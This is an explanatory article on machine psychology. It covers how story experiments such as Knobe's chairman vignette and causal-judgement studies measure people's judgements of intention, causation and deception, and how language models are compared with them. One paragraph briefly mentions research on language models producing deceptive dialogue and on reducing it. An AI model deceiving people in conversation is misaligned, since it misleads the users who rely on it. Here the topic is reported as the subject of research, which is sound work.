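# Measuring whether AI systems judge intention, causation and deception as people do

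## What the tests ask and how a story experiment works

To study how people ordinarily judge conduct, psychologists and philosophers give them short stories and ask a fixed question about each one, such as whether a character acted on purpose, caused an accident or was lying. Researchers now give the same stories to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and compare their answers with people's.

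In one such story, John speeds home to hide an anniversary present from his parents and hits another car at an intersection. A second version replaces the present with a vial of cocaine and leaves the rest of the story unchanged.

Alicke (1992), in *Culpable Causation*, gave 174 psychology students one of the two versions and asked them to complete the sentence "The primary cause of this accident was". Of the 87 who read about the present, 43 named John, compared with 69 of the 87 who read about the cocaine. What John had left out at home has no physical effect on the accident, so the difference has to come from his motive. When several things contribute to a harm, people tend to name the most blameworthy of them as the cause. The students' answers follow this rule, though none of them had to state it and many would probably have rejected it on paper.

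Alicke attributed these judgements to a desire to blame whoever is most at fault. *Causal superseding*, a later article on judgements of the same kind, reports a rival view, that the effect comes from any departure from a norm, whether prescriptive (what people ought to do) or statistical (what they usually do). The two versions of John's story cannot show which view is right, because hiding cocaine from one's parents is both wrong and unusual.

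### Conditions, questions and baselines

Researchers call such a short story a vignette, and two versions that differ only in the feature under test a matched pair. Philosophers took up the method in earnest around 2000, most famously with Joshua Knobe's story of a company chairman whose plan harms or helps the environment. Each version a participant might receive is a condition. Alicke's experiment had six, because he combined the two motives with three other contributors to the crash: oil on the road, a branch hiding the stop sign, and a second driver who ran the stop sign. The combinations show that the motive still matters when there is someone else to blame. When the second driver had run the stop sign, 8 of 29 students named John if he was hiding a present, and 17 of 29 if he was hiding cocaine.

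Each of Alicke's students read only one version, so the design was between-subjects. In a within-subject design, each participant reads both versions. This takes fewer people because each person's two answers can be compared, but participants can notice the changed words and try to keep their answers consistent. With a language model, the experimenter can easily keep the versions separate by opening a new session for each one.

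The form of the question affects the size of the result. After finishing the sentence, the same students rated from 0 to 10 how far John was the cause. The average was 5.70 in the story with the present and 6.50 in the story with the cocaine, a modest difference compared with the gap of thirty percentage points between the two groups' written answers. A student who leans only slightly towards John will still write him down when asked for one cause, whereas a rating shows how slight the lean is. So a model's ratings can't be compared well with people's choices of a single cause.

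Yes/no questions are simpler to score but need many people per story. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) took 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers and collected 25 yes/no answers to each. It counted a story as ambiguous when the share of "yes" answers fell within ten percentage points of 50%. More than a third of the stories (75 of 206) were ambiguous, so they had no clear majority for a model to match.

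The human baseline is the set of human answers that researchers compare a model's answers against. It always comes from a particular group, such as American psychology students in 1992 or workers on an online platform thirty years later, and it contains noise. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in *CogGym*, a collection of 258 experiments from 100 papers, by randomly splitting the human participants into halves and comparing the two halves' average answers. On experiments presented as text, R² (the square of the correlation, where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.93 after a standard correction for sample size. They also had 521 new participants repeat 15 of the experiments, and the new averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84. This second figure is a fairer estimate of how closely one group's answers will match another's.

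### How a language model answers

Treating a language model as the participant in such an experiment is called "machine psychology". Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Psychology*, use the term for research that varies a model's inputs and studies its outputs without examining its internal workings. Thilo Hagendorff introduced the term in the paper's first version, in March 2023. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) traces the older idea of giving machines human tests to a 1964 program that solved parts of intelligence tests. Unlike the questions on an intelligence test, the question of whether John caused the crash has no answer key.

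Using the term does not imply that models have minds. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) tested four models on eight published studies. They use "intuitions" and "cognitive processes" for convenience and stay neutral on whether models have them.

What a language model does at each step is assign probabilities to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ye and colleagues write this as

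P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) = f(x₍<ₜ₎; θ)

where x₍<ₜ₎ is all the text so far, xₜ is the next token, and θ stands for the billions of numbers that training has fixed. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, compare the result to an enormous die on which likelier words occupy more sides. The model rolls, adds the word to the text, and rolls again with a new die until it comes up with a marker for the end.

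A base model has learned only to predict the next token, from a very large body of text. When given a vignette and a question, it continues the text in the way similar texts usually do, so it may write a second question instead of an answer. Developers turn a base model into a fine-tuned model by training it further on worked examples and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and replies in ways people prefer. Nearly all public chatbots are fine-tuned models, and most experiments use them.

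Temperature controls how much the answers vary. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2 at temperature 1, those probabilities become about 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2, and about 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token. Almeida and colleagues found that the same setting had different effects in different models. After a few trials, they settled on 1.2 for GPT-4 and 0.85 for Claude 2.1.

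A run is one answer from a fresh session. Ten runs of a model are not equivalent to answers from ten people. Wu and colleagues took ten runs per question from each of 50 models and found that the answers hardly varied, whereas a group of people's would have varied more. To compare the spread of models' answers with that of people's, they had to ask the models what share of answers each option would get.

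Instead of sampling answers, an experimenter can read the model's probabilities directly. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.10, with the rest spread over other words, the share for "Yes" is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 0.75, which can be compared with the percentage of people who said yes. Nie and colleagues did this where they could, asked chat models for a written answer instead, and warned against comparing the two kinds of result. Experimenters often can't choose which method to use. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested twelve recent models in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, but could not get token scores or set the temperature for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

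### What it means for a model to agree with people

The loosest kind of agreement is giving the same average answer as people. Schröder and colleagues describe a well-known case from 2023 in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. But the scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to serious harm, so they were easy to put in roughly the right order. On the more varied experiments in *CogGym*, the best of 50 models dating from April 2024 to April 2026 reached an R² of 0.59 on text.

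A stricter test is whether a model's judgments change as people's do when one feature of a story changes. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of those moral scenarios and altered a few words, sometimes a single letter. When "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him", people's average rating rose from −2.94, clearly wrong, to 0.48, about neutral. The rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, barely changed, from −3.9 to −3.82. It also changed little when an elderly neighbour shut out of a lift became an elderly mosquito. But when someone "took" a wounded combatant's hand instead of "broke" it, the model's rating rose by 1.35 points and people's by 1.14. The model therefore responded to some changes in wording, but its near-human averages on the original scenarios gave no sign that it would rate shaving the elder almost the same as shaming him.

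Beyond both lies the same underlying process, and here the study by Sun and colleagues is instructive, although it concerns shopping. They asked models to choose between a standard and a premium product, for example two jars of jam, after a cue that suggested either a treat or a routine purchase. In the theory of human choice they were testing, a buyer values each jar at

u = α_Q·q − α_P·p

where q is quality, p is price, and the two α's are the attention each receives. A treat raises the weight on quality relative to price, and that is why people then buy the fancy jam. All twelve models chose the premium product more often after the treat cue, on average more than twice as often. Sun and colleagues then varied prices and qualities to estimate the weights in the ten models whose token scores they could read. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both shifts that the theory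 predicts, less sensitivity to price and more to quality. The models moved as people do, and mostly not for the reason the theory gives. That conclusion does depend on the theory being right about people.

Suppose a model names John as the cause more often when he has cocaine, by exactly the students' margin. Any of three processes could produce that gap. John's guilt might influence the model's judgment of the cause. The model might compare the crash with an imagined one in which John behaves normally, a comparison that some psychologists think comes to mind more readily when someone has broken a norm. Or training may have left it with only an association between talk of drugs and talk of blame. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only by testing other stories. For instance, if the cocaine belongs to the driver John hits, a model relying on the association might still blame John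 more, but one influenced by his guilt should not.

Hagendorff and colleagues treat designing such controls as the field's central task. They also warn against the reverse mistake of concluding that a model lacks a concept because it misses an effect in one vignette. The model may have the concept and fail to use it there, just as people who know arithmetic sometimes get easy sums wrong.

Two 2026 papers apply the point about process to models built to predict human choices. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts that a close fit to behaviour shows a model can predict decisions, but denies that it explains how people make them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines Centaur, a model fine-tuned on some ten million human responses, and calls the leap from similar behaviour to similar computation the "ascription fallacy". Neither paper dismisses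 behaviour as evidence. Almeida and colleagues ask whether models and people take similar abstract steps from story to verdict, which would not require chips to work like neurons. Behaviour can help narrow down those steps, and *The Personality Illusion* (2025) recommends combining behavioural evidence with methods that look inside the model.

### What the tests are for

How much agreement is enough depends on the use. Some researchers would like models to stand in for human participants, which would save time and money. To do this, a model has to respond to changed features as people do, and by the right amount. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate the participants of 70 American survey experiments. The effects it predicted correlated strongly with the real ones, even for studies that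 appeared after its training data ended. But the predicted effects were too large, by a factor of about two according to Bickley, an economist who reviewed the work. Bickley thinks such forecasts can help researchers plan a study but can't replace running it. The sceptics cited by Schröder and colleagues go further and argue that if every simulation needs checking against human data, researchers might as well use the human data.

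Other people want to predict how a model will judge the people it reads about. For example, an employer who uses a model to summarise complaints needs to know whether it will call an accident deliberate if someone foresaw it. For this purpose, consistency matters more than likeness to human judgement, because a model that is consistently harsher than people is still predictable. How the model reaches its judgements matters again when the complaints no longer resemble the test stories.

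The remaining purpose is to check that a model's concepts match those of the people who instruct it. If a model is told never to deceive a customer, for example, whether it follows the instruction as intended depends on what it counts as deceiving. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that what people value depends on the concepts they use to make sense of a situation, so a system that ignores those concepts can misread their values. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) therefore want work on shared concepts to come before work on shared values.

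Judging whether someone is being deceptive and deceiving someone are separate abilities, and studies of AI models have tested both. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), models judged whether texts written by other people were deceptive, and relied heavily on whether the content was factually plausible. Plausibility is a poor guide to lying, since an honest person can be mistaken and a liar can tell a likely story. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), models produced the dialogues, and 20 people rated 60 of them for deceptiveness from 1 to 5. How well a model spots lies may not predict how honest it is in conversation. The story experiments test how models judge deception.

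## Testing judgements of intentional action

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people ever intentionally bring about side effects, the results of an action that a person foresees but doesn't aim at. Alfred Mele argued in 2001 that they never do, while Michael Bratman argued that they sometimes do. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) put the question to people in a Manhattan park, expecting their answers to depend on whether the side effect was good or bad.

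In Knobe's story, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman about a new program that will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers, "I don't care at all about harming the environment", and says he just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the program, and it harms the environment. In the other version, the program helps the environment, and the chairman cares just as little. Knobe gave each of 78 people one version. Of those who read the harm version, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read the help version said he had helped it intentionally.

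The chairman has the same foresight and the same motive in both versions, so people can't have been judging by those alone. This asymmetry is called the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect. To check that it wasn't limited to stories about companies and pollution, Knobe gave another 42 people a story about a lieutenant who orders a squad to the top of a hill and doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. When the move took them into the enemy's line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally, but when it took them out of the line of fire, 30% said he had done so intentionally.

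Knobe also asked people to rate, on a scale from 0 to 6, how much blame or praise the chairman and the lieutenant deserved. Blame averaged 4.8 and praise 1.4, and people who gave more of either were more likely to call the side effect intentional (a correlation of 0.53). Because Knobe pooled the harm and help versions, part of this correlation reflects the difference between the two versions.

### Replications and differences between groups

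The effect has held up unusually well. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories, giving each study to about half of the samples. The median standardised effect, which is the difference between conditions divided by the spread of the answers, fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. Knobe's effect grew from 1.45 to 1.75, according to *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications.

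The best figures for a whole population come from Germany. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, gave a slightly shortened chairman story to 2,295 people from a random sample of private households. Of those who read about the harm, 90.5% called it intentional, while 92.5% of those who read about the help said it was not. The gap was 83 percentage points, compared with 59 in Knobe's study in a park. The larger gap may reflect the better sample, but the language, wording and date also differ. The link with blame and praise also holds within each version. On a scale from 1 to 6, people who called the harm intentional gave the chairman an average of 5.3 for blame, and those who didn't gave him 3.7. For the help, the corresponding averages for praise were 3.9 and 2.3. These figures don't establish whether people blame the chairman because they think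 he acted intentionally or the other way round.

The gap varied between groups. It was about 20 points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among natives, after adjustment for other characteristics. It was 13 points smaller among people with children under nine and 7 points smaller among members of a religious community. It was about 11 points larger among managers than non-managers, and about 5 points larger among women than men, though the gender difference was only weakly significant. The researchers tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and they present the differences as hypotheses for later studies. When they kept only the strongest predictors, gender and religion dropped out, leaving immigration, managerial position and children. The immigrant result rests on about a hundred people per version, and the researchers suggest that either moral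 norms or command of German could explain it.

These differences matter when a researcher compares a model with "people". For immigrant men with a religion and young children, the German analysis predicts that 71% would call the harm intentional and 43% would call the help intentional. For native women in managerial positions without a religion, it predicts 97% and 1%. These figures are extrapolated from a statistical model, and the story a person read still explained far more of the variation in answers than anything about the person.

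In one study, *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh wrote eight harm stories and eight help stories and gave each story to 26 Iranian university students, 416 in all. According to the abstract, none of the stories showed the asymmetry. That would be striking, because 26 people per story are enough to detect a gap as large as Knobe's, which would be about 21 "yes" answers for a harm story and 6 for a help story.

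The reported statistics don't support this conclusion. The abstract gives one chi-square value for the harm stories (106.87) and another for the help stories (39.45), both significant. A chi-square test checks whether counts differ from what one would expect by chance. A test on the harm stories alone can show that the answers were lopsided or that they differed between stories, but not how they compare with the answers to the help stories. The two values are compatible with Knobe's result. If each compares "yes" with "no" among the 208 students in a condition, the split was roughly 86% to 14% for harm and 72% to 28% for help. The side-effect effect is strong if most students said "yes" to harm and "no" to help, but small if most said "yes" to both. The abstract doesn't give the number of "yes" answers to each story, which would show which of these happened. Until those numbers are known,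 the study is a reason to test more stories in Persian, but a weak reason to doubt the effect.

### Five explanations and the stories that separate them

Adam Feltz's review, *The Knobe Effect*, sorts the explanations by whether they appeal to the concept of intentional action itself. Knobe's explanation does, because he holds that the difference between good and bad is part of how people apply the concept. Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, sets out a later version of this view as a short procedure. If a result is good, people ask whether the agent was aiming at it, and call it unintentional if it was only a side effect. If it is bad, they ask only whether the agent foresaw it. Knobe expects such a procedure because people use the concept to decide whom to praise and blame, and what matters for blame differs from what matters for praise.

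A side effect need not be immoral for people to judge that it was brought about intentionally. Knobe and Gabriel Mendlow wrote a story about Susan, the president of a computer company, who approves a plan that will raise sales in Massachusetts and lower them by a slightly smaller amount in New Jersey. Machery reports that 75% of people said she lowered the New Jersey sales intentionally. The story is useful for testing because Susan's choice has a downside, but hardly anyone would call it immoral.

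Thomas Nadelhoffer thinks that people misapply the concept of intentional action. In his view, the harm story provokes an emotional reaction that distorts their judgement. Without it, they would say in both versions that the chairman did not bring about the side effect intentionally. Alicke, whose students blamed the driver with the cocaine, also regards the answers as a kind of mistake. If they are right, people should give the same answer about a good side effect and a bad one that gives no cause for blame, but Susan's story counts against this.

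Evidence is mixed on whether emotion affects judgements of intention. Ngo, Kelly and colleagues (2015), in *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality*, analysed the answers and brain scans of 16 people. They found that stronger negative reactions went with higher ratings of intention for harm, but not for help. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* (2017) concluded instead that morality's influence on these judgements does not work through emotion. An earlier study had found the usual asymmetry between harm and help in patients whose brain injuries had blunted their emotions, but Ngo and colleagues reply that those patients still had a working amygdala, the region they consider important.

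A tester can avoid the dispute by varying blame directly, as Alicke did with John's motive. For example, the chairman could need the money to keep the company's hospital open. The harm to the environment and his foresight of it would be the same, but he would deserve less blame. If blame drives people's answers, fewer of them should call the harm intentional. If they follow Knobe's procedure, their answers should stay the same, because nothing relevant to it has changed.

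Machery's own explanation doesn't depend on morality or blame. He suggests that people see the harm as a cost the chairman accepts to make a profit, and that they think people incur such costs intentionally. Helping the environment isn't a cost to him, so this reasoning doesn't apply. Machery tested this on 126 students with two stories about Joe, who wants the biggest smoothie in the shop. In one, the cashier tells him the price has gone up by a dollar, and 95% of students said he paid the extra dollar intentionally. In the other, the smoothie comes in a commemorative cup, and 45% said he got the cup intentionally. Joe doesn't care about the dollar or the cup, and large majorities rated both actions as neither blameworthy nor praiseworthy.

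In this pair, paying is how Joe gets his smoothie. Nearly everyone agrees that people intentionally do what they must do to reach a goal, so the 95% may have nothing to do with costs. Machery replies to this objection that it is simpler to explain the judgements about the dollar and the harm in the same way. Susan's story avoids the problem, since losing customers in New Jersey is not how she gains them in Massachusetts.

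In Machery's second pair of stories, John diverts a runaway trolley away from five workmen. In one story, it kills a workman on the side track. In the other, diverting it saves the five and also a dog, and John thinks to himself that he doesn't care about saving the dog. Of the students asked about intention, 56% said that John intentionally caused the workman's death and 23% that he intentionally saved the dog. Other students mostly found both outcomes appropriate for John to bring about. Machery argues that Knobe should therefore have predicted no difference in judgements of intention. But a death can be bad even when the decision that led to it was right, and under Knobe's procedure a foreseen bad result is enough to count as intentional. The stories also differ in more than the harm John accepts to save the five, because only the dog story describes him as indifferent to the side effect.

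To separate Machery's view from Knobe's, a tester needs a bad side effect that nobody could regard as a sacrifice. For example, a thief plans to blow open a jeweller's safe. His accomplice mentions that the explosion will also ruin the bakery next door, and calls this a bonus because the baker once reported them to the police. The thief agrees, but says he doesn't care about the bakery and only wants the jewels. The ruined bakery is bad and foreseen, so on Knobe's view people should say that he ruined it intentionally. On Machery's view they should hesitate, because the thief isn't giving anything up.

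Richard Holton, and separately Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo, proposed in 2010 that judgements of intentional action depend on whether the agent knowingly breaks a norm. People follow norms as a matter of course, so knowingly breaking one reveals more about what they want than following one does. The chairman who harms the environment breaks a norm, while the one who helps it does what people should do anyway.

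This also predicts the effect outside morality, and *The Side-Effect Effect in Children Is Robust* (2015) reports that in children the effect is not specific to the moral status of what happens. A result from Ngo and colleagues fits less well. People rated the conduct in a help story as less intentional the rarer they thought it was. If departing from what people usually do were enough, rare conduct should have seemed more intentional. The norm may therefore have to be prescriptive.

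In the original story, harming the environment is both bad and a breach of a norm. A tester can separate the two by using an unjust law. The owner of a shipping company wants to open a profitable route, and her assistant tells her that it will break a law against carrying refugees to safety. Nobody enforces the law. She says she cares about neither the law nor the refugees. The tester then asks whether she broke the law intentionally. Most readers will think it good that the refugees escape, so Knobe's procedure gives "no" while the norm account gives "yes". A second version, in which the new route complies with the law and leaves the refugees stranded, reverses the predictions, which makes the pair especially informative.

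Fred Adams and Annie Steadman explain Knobe's finding by what people imply in conversation. Someone who says that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally seems to be excusing him, so people who want to blame him say that he harmed it intentionally, whatever they think the word strictly means. Knobe, replying in 2004, noted that they accept his finding about ordinary language but dispute what it shows about the concept of intentional action.

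The German questionnaire offers some evidence against Adams and Steadman, because it asked about blame before intention. People had already had the chance to say what they thought of the chairman, and nine in ten still answered "yes" to the question about intention. A stronger test would add a third answer, that he knew about the harm and went ahead but did not cause it intentionally. If Adams and Steadman are right, many readers should choose this answer, because it lets them deny the intention without seeming to excuse him.

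### The 80 stories of Ngo and colleagues

Ngo and colleagues wrote 40 pairs of stories that researchers can use to test the effect on more than one example. In each story, as in the chairman's, an agent acts for some other reason, knows about the side effect and doesn't care about it. The side effect is harmful in one version and helpful in the other. In a first experiment, 283 people from Duke University and the surrounding area read 15 of the pairs and rated how intentionally the side effects were brought about, from 1 ("not intentionally at all") to 8 ("completely intentionally"). Harmful side effects scored about 1.4 points higher than helpful ones. Participants in a brain-scanning experiment read all 40 pairs.

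As people in the experiment worked through many stories in a row, their ratings of harm fell and their ratings of help rose. This is another reason to give a language model each story in a new session.

Ngo and colleagues also gave 386 people online a version of the chairman story in which the plan turns the product yellow. This version aroused almost no emotion, yet people rated the colour change as more intentional than helping the environment. So something must be lowering the ratings for help as well as raising those for harm. In a follow-up survey, 76% of those who read about the chairman who helped the environment had a negative attitude towards him, which may explain the lower ratings. Ngo and colleagues think that people withhold credit from someone so indifferent to doing good.

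Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti, Zucchelli and colleagues (2025), in *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?*, selected eight pairs from the set and gave 172 Italians either the harmful or the helpful versions. On a scale from 0 to 7, intentionality ratings averaged 5.23 for harmful side effects and 2.82 for helpful ones. People who described themselves as more rational or open-minded thinkers rated harm as somewhat less intentional, but skill at solving logic puzzles made no significant difference. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tested language models on all 80 stories and compared the results with a human gap of 3.15 points.

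The set has two limitations. In the scanner versions, Ngo and colleagues deliberately varied small details between the harmful and helpful stories so that people couldn't guess what was coming. The pairs are therefore not strictly matched, and a tester should even out the wording. More seriously, all the bad side effects involve harm, and harm of this kind is usually also blameworthy, costly and against a norm. A tester can use the set to check whether a model has the asymmetry across many situations, but not to tell which of the five explanations fits the model's answers.

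### Which stories to give a model

A good test starts with stories that have obvious answers. In one, the program harms the environment and nobody could have known that it would. In another, the chairman starts the program to help the environment. People should call the harm unintentional and the help intentional. A model that has only learned to associate bad outcomes with "intentional" and good ones with "unintentional" would reproduce Knobe's result but get both of these stories wrong.

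The two original chairman stories come next because they have the best human data. They are also the most likely to have appeared in a model's training data, so the test can't rely on them alone. The eight pairs from the Italian study add less familiar situations with recent human ratings. The yellow product case belongs here too, since it can show whether a gap comes from higher ratings for harm, lower ratings for help, or both.

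The remaining stories separate the explanations. The table gives the answer that each one predicts to the question of whether the agent acted intentionally.

| Story | Badness (Knobe) | Blame (Nadelhoffer, Alicke) | Accepted cost (Machery) | Broken norm (Holton; Uttich and Lombrozo) | Conversation (Adams and Steadman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susan's plan lowers sales in New Jersey | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
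| The chairman harms the environment to keep a hospital open | Yes | Fewer say yes | Yes | Yes | Fewer say yes |
| The thief's explosion ruins the bakery | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The shipowner's route breaks an unjust law | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| The original harm story, with the third answer added | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fewer say yes |

No two columns are the same, so the whole pattern of answers can support one explanation over the others, which a single story could not do. Some entries are debatable. For example, a defender of the norm account might say that company presidents are supposed to raise sales everywhere, which would change the "no" for Susan to a "yes". Each row therefore needs several stories with different characters and settings.

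Each story also needs a counterpart with a good or harmless side effect. In Susan's, the plan could raise sales in both states when she cares only about Massachusetts. Without this counterpart, a "yes" to the original story might just mean that the model calls everything a company president does intentional.

The hospital, bakery and shipping stories are new, and people may not answer them as the theories predict. A tester should collect human answers before comparing a model with people, and should give both the same question and answer options. The tester should ask about blame in a separate session or ask different participants, so that an answer about blame can't influence the answer about intention.

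## Testing judgements of causation and responsibility

The chairman in Knobe's story makes his decision alone, so nobody doubts who harmed the environment. When two people contribute to a problem, people must also judge which of them caused it, and rules affect that judgement too. *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (Knobe and Fraser, 2008) demonstrated this with a story about pens.

In one vignette, the receptionist of a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors should buy their own. Professors take them too, despite the receptionist's emails. One Monday morning, an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message, but there are no pens left. People agreed much more that the professor had caused the problem than that the assistant had.

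Smith and the assistant did the same thing at the same time. Professors also habitually take pens, so Smith broke a prescriptive norm without breaking a statistical one. That makes the story more informative than Alicke's, in which the two kinds of norm could not be separated.

The professor and the assistant differ in more than their permission to take pens, however, so a test needs two versions of the story that differ only in that permission. In 2015, Jonathan Phillips and colleagues wrote a version in which professors may take the pens too. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) reports that people were then significantly less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. In a similar pair from Schwenkler and Sievers's *Cause, ‘Cause’, and Norm*, agreement that Smith caused the problem averaged 5.32 on a seven-point scale when the rules forbade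 him to take pens and 3.70 when they allowed it.

Another variation sets the two kinds of norm against each other. In a 2009 study that Icard and colleagues describe, the assistants had permission but never took pens, while the professors had no permission but always took them. People still tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not.

The effect is starker when people have to choose an answer. In an experiment in *The good, the bad, and the timely*, Alice and Zoe log in to a computer at the same time, with a neutral result. When neither broke a rule, 81.5% of participants said both were the cause. When Zoe violated company policy, 74 of 92 participants named only Zoe.

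### When one act is enough

The pen story has a conjunctive structure, meaning that the outcome requires both people's acts. Suppose that two pens were left and the receptionist needed one to write her message. She could have written it if either the professor or the assistant had not taken a pen. If she needed two pens, one for herself and one for a visitor, either person's act alone would have meant she had too few. The structure would then be disjunctive, although the story's wording would hardly change and both people would act as before.

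*Causal superseding*, the article on rival explanations of Alicke's result, used a story about a motion detector to vary the causal structure. Suzy and Billy enter a room together and the detector goes off. In one version it responds only to two people, and in the other to one or more. Suzy is always where she should be, but in some versions Billy should have stayed out. When the detector needed two people, participants rated Suzy as less of a cause if Billy was breaking the rule. When one person was enough, his rule-breaking made no difference to her rating.

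The same happened with chance events. Alex wins a game if a coin comes up heads and two dice total more than 2, as they almost certainly will. People rated the coin as less of a cause of his win if the dice had to total more than 11, which is very unlikely. When either the coin or the dice alone was enough to win, the odds on the dice did not have this effect.

Icard and colleagues kept this method but asked about the person whose conduct varied. They recruited 480 American workers on an online platform, and each read one version of one of four stories. The stories involved the motion detector, a collapsing bridge, lost computer data and a car that starts. Participants rated their agreement with a statement such as "Billy caused the motion detector to go off" from 1 to 7. Another 480 people read four stories in which the cause was unlikely instead of forbidden. The table gives the average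 ratings for the cause when it broke the norm and when it did not.

| Kind of norm | Structure | Norm broken | Norm kept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Conjunctive | 5.61 | 3.37 | +2.24 |
| Prescriptive | Disjunctive | 3.25 | 4.18 | −0.93 |
| Statistical | Conjunctive | 5.58 | 4.58 | +1.00 |
| Statistical | Disjunctive | 3.89 | 4.67 | −0.78 |

When Billy broke a norm, people judged him to be more of a cause if the outcome required both people, and less of a cause if one was enough. The researchers call the first effect abnormal inflation and the second abnormal deflation. Both effects appeared in more than one story. The size of abnormal deflation did not differ significantly between stories in either experiment, but abnormal inflation from prescriptive norms was weaker in the story about the car, the only one with a good outcome.

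These averages exclude anyone who answered either of two check questions about the rule and the structure incorrectly. Icard and colleagues excluded 54 people from the first experiment and 110 from the second, nearly a quarter of that sample. A language model should answer such questions too, since its rating means little if it has confused "at least one person" with "two people".

The reversal makes the experiment a good test for models, because a model that merely associated rule-breaking with causing trouble would match people's judgements in the conjunctive stories but reverse them in the disjunctive ones.

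### The measure of causal strength

To explain the pattern, Icard and colleagues suggest that people judge a cause by imagining alternatives to what happened. Call the event under judgement C, the other contributing event A, and the outcome E. Sometimes a person imagines that C did not happen and checks whether E would have failed to happen as well. This tests whether C was necessary. At other times the person imagines that C did happen, lets the other circumstances vary, and checks whether E still follows. This tests whether C was sufficient. The strength of C is the share of these checks that succeed, over many repetitions:

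strength of C = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

P(C) is the probability that the person imagines C happening. It depends on both how often such events happen and whether they ought to happen, because people more readily imagine what is normal in either sense. If a rule forbids the professor from taking a pen, people can easily imagine him leaving it alone, so P(C) is low.

In the conjunctive case, C was certainly necessary, so its necessity is 1. It is sufficient only if A happens too, so its sufficiency is P(A). In the disjunctive case, A happened anyway and would have brought about E alone, so the necessity of C is 0. But C guarantees the outcome whatever else happens, so its sufficiency is 1. Putting these values into the formula gives

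conjunctive: strength of C = (1 − P(C)) + P(C) × P(A)

disjunctive: strength of C = P(C)

Suppose, for illustration, that an act that breaks the rule has probability 0.1 and one that keeps it has probability 0.9. If the professor breaks the rule and the outcome requires both acts, his strength is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The assistant's values are the reverse, with P(C) = 0.9 and P(A) = 0.1, so her strength is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. If either act alone is enough, the professor's strength is 0.1 and the assistant's is 0.9. The next table gives the professor's strength under every combination of rules.

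| Who may take pens | Conjunctive | Disjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| Only the assistant | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.91 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.91 | 0.1 |
| Only the professor | 0.19 | 0.9 |

The original comparison between the professor and the assistant does not show whose rating changed. When both may take pens and the outcome requires both acts, each has a causal strength of 0.91. Forbidding the professor raises his strength by only 0.08 but lowers the assistant's by 0.72, so most of the gap between them arises because the assistant seems less of a cause. To separate the two changes, a tester needs the version in which both have permission, and should ask about each person.

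The formula also predicts that the professor's rule-breaking should matter more when the assistant is breaking a rule too. In the table, forbidding him to take pens raises his strength from 0.91 to 0.99 if the assistant has permission, and from 0.19 to 0.91 if she doesn't. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, tested this prediction in one study of 1,000 people on moral rules and another of 3,000 people on how organs and machine parts ought to work. They had no reason apart from the formula to expect this effect, and they found robust evidence for it.

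The formula predicts the size of the effects less accurately. When a norm violation lowers P(C), strength should fall by the same amount in the disjunctive case. In the conjunctive case, it should rise by that amount multiplied by 1 − P(A), which can't be more than 1. Deflation should therefore be at least as large as inflation. In both experiments it was smaller, and for prescriptive norms it was less than half as large.

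Icard and colleagues use the formula to predict the direction of the effects, and a point on an agreement scale need not stand for a fixed amount of causal strength, so this imbalance doesn't refute their account. But we would expect it if people also rated rule-breakers higher because they blamed them. Blame would add to the inflation and offset some of the deflation. This should happen mainly for prescriptive norms, and the imbalance was greater for those norms. Icard and colleagues accept that more than one process may be at work.

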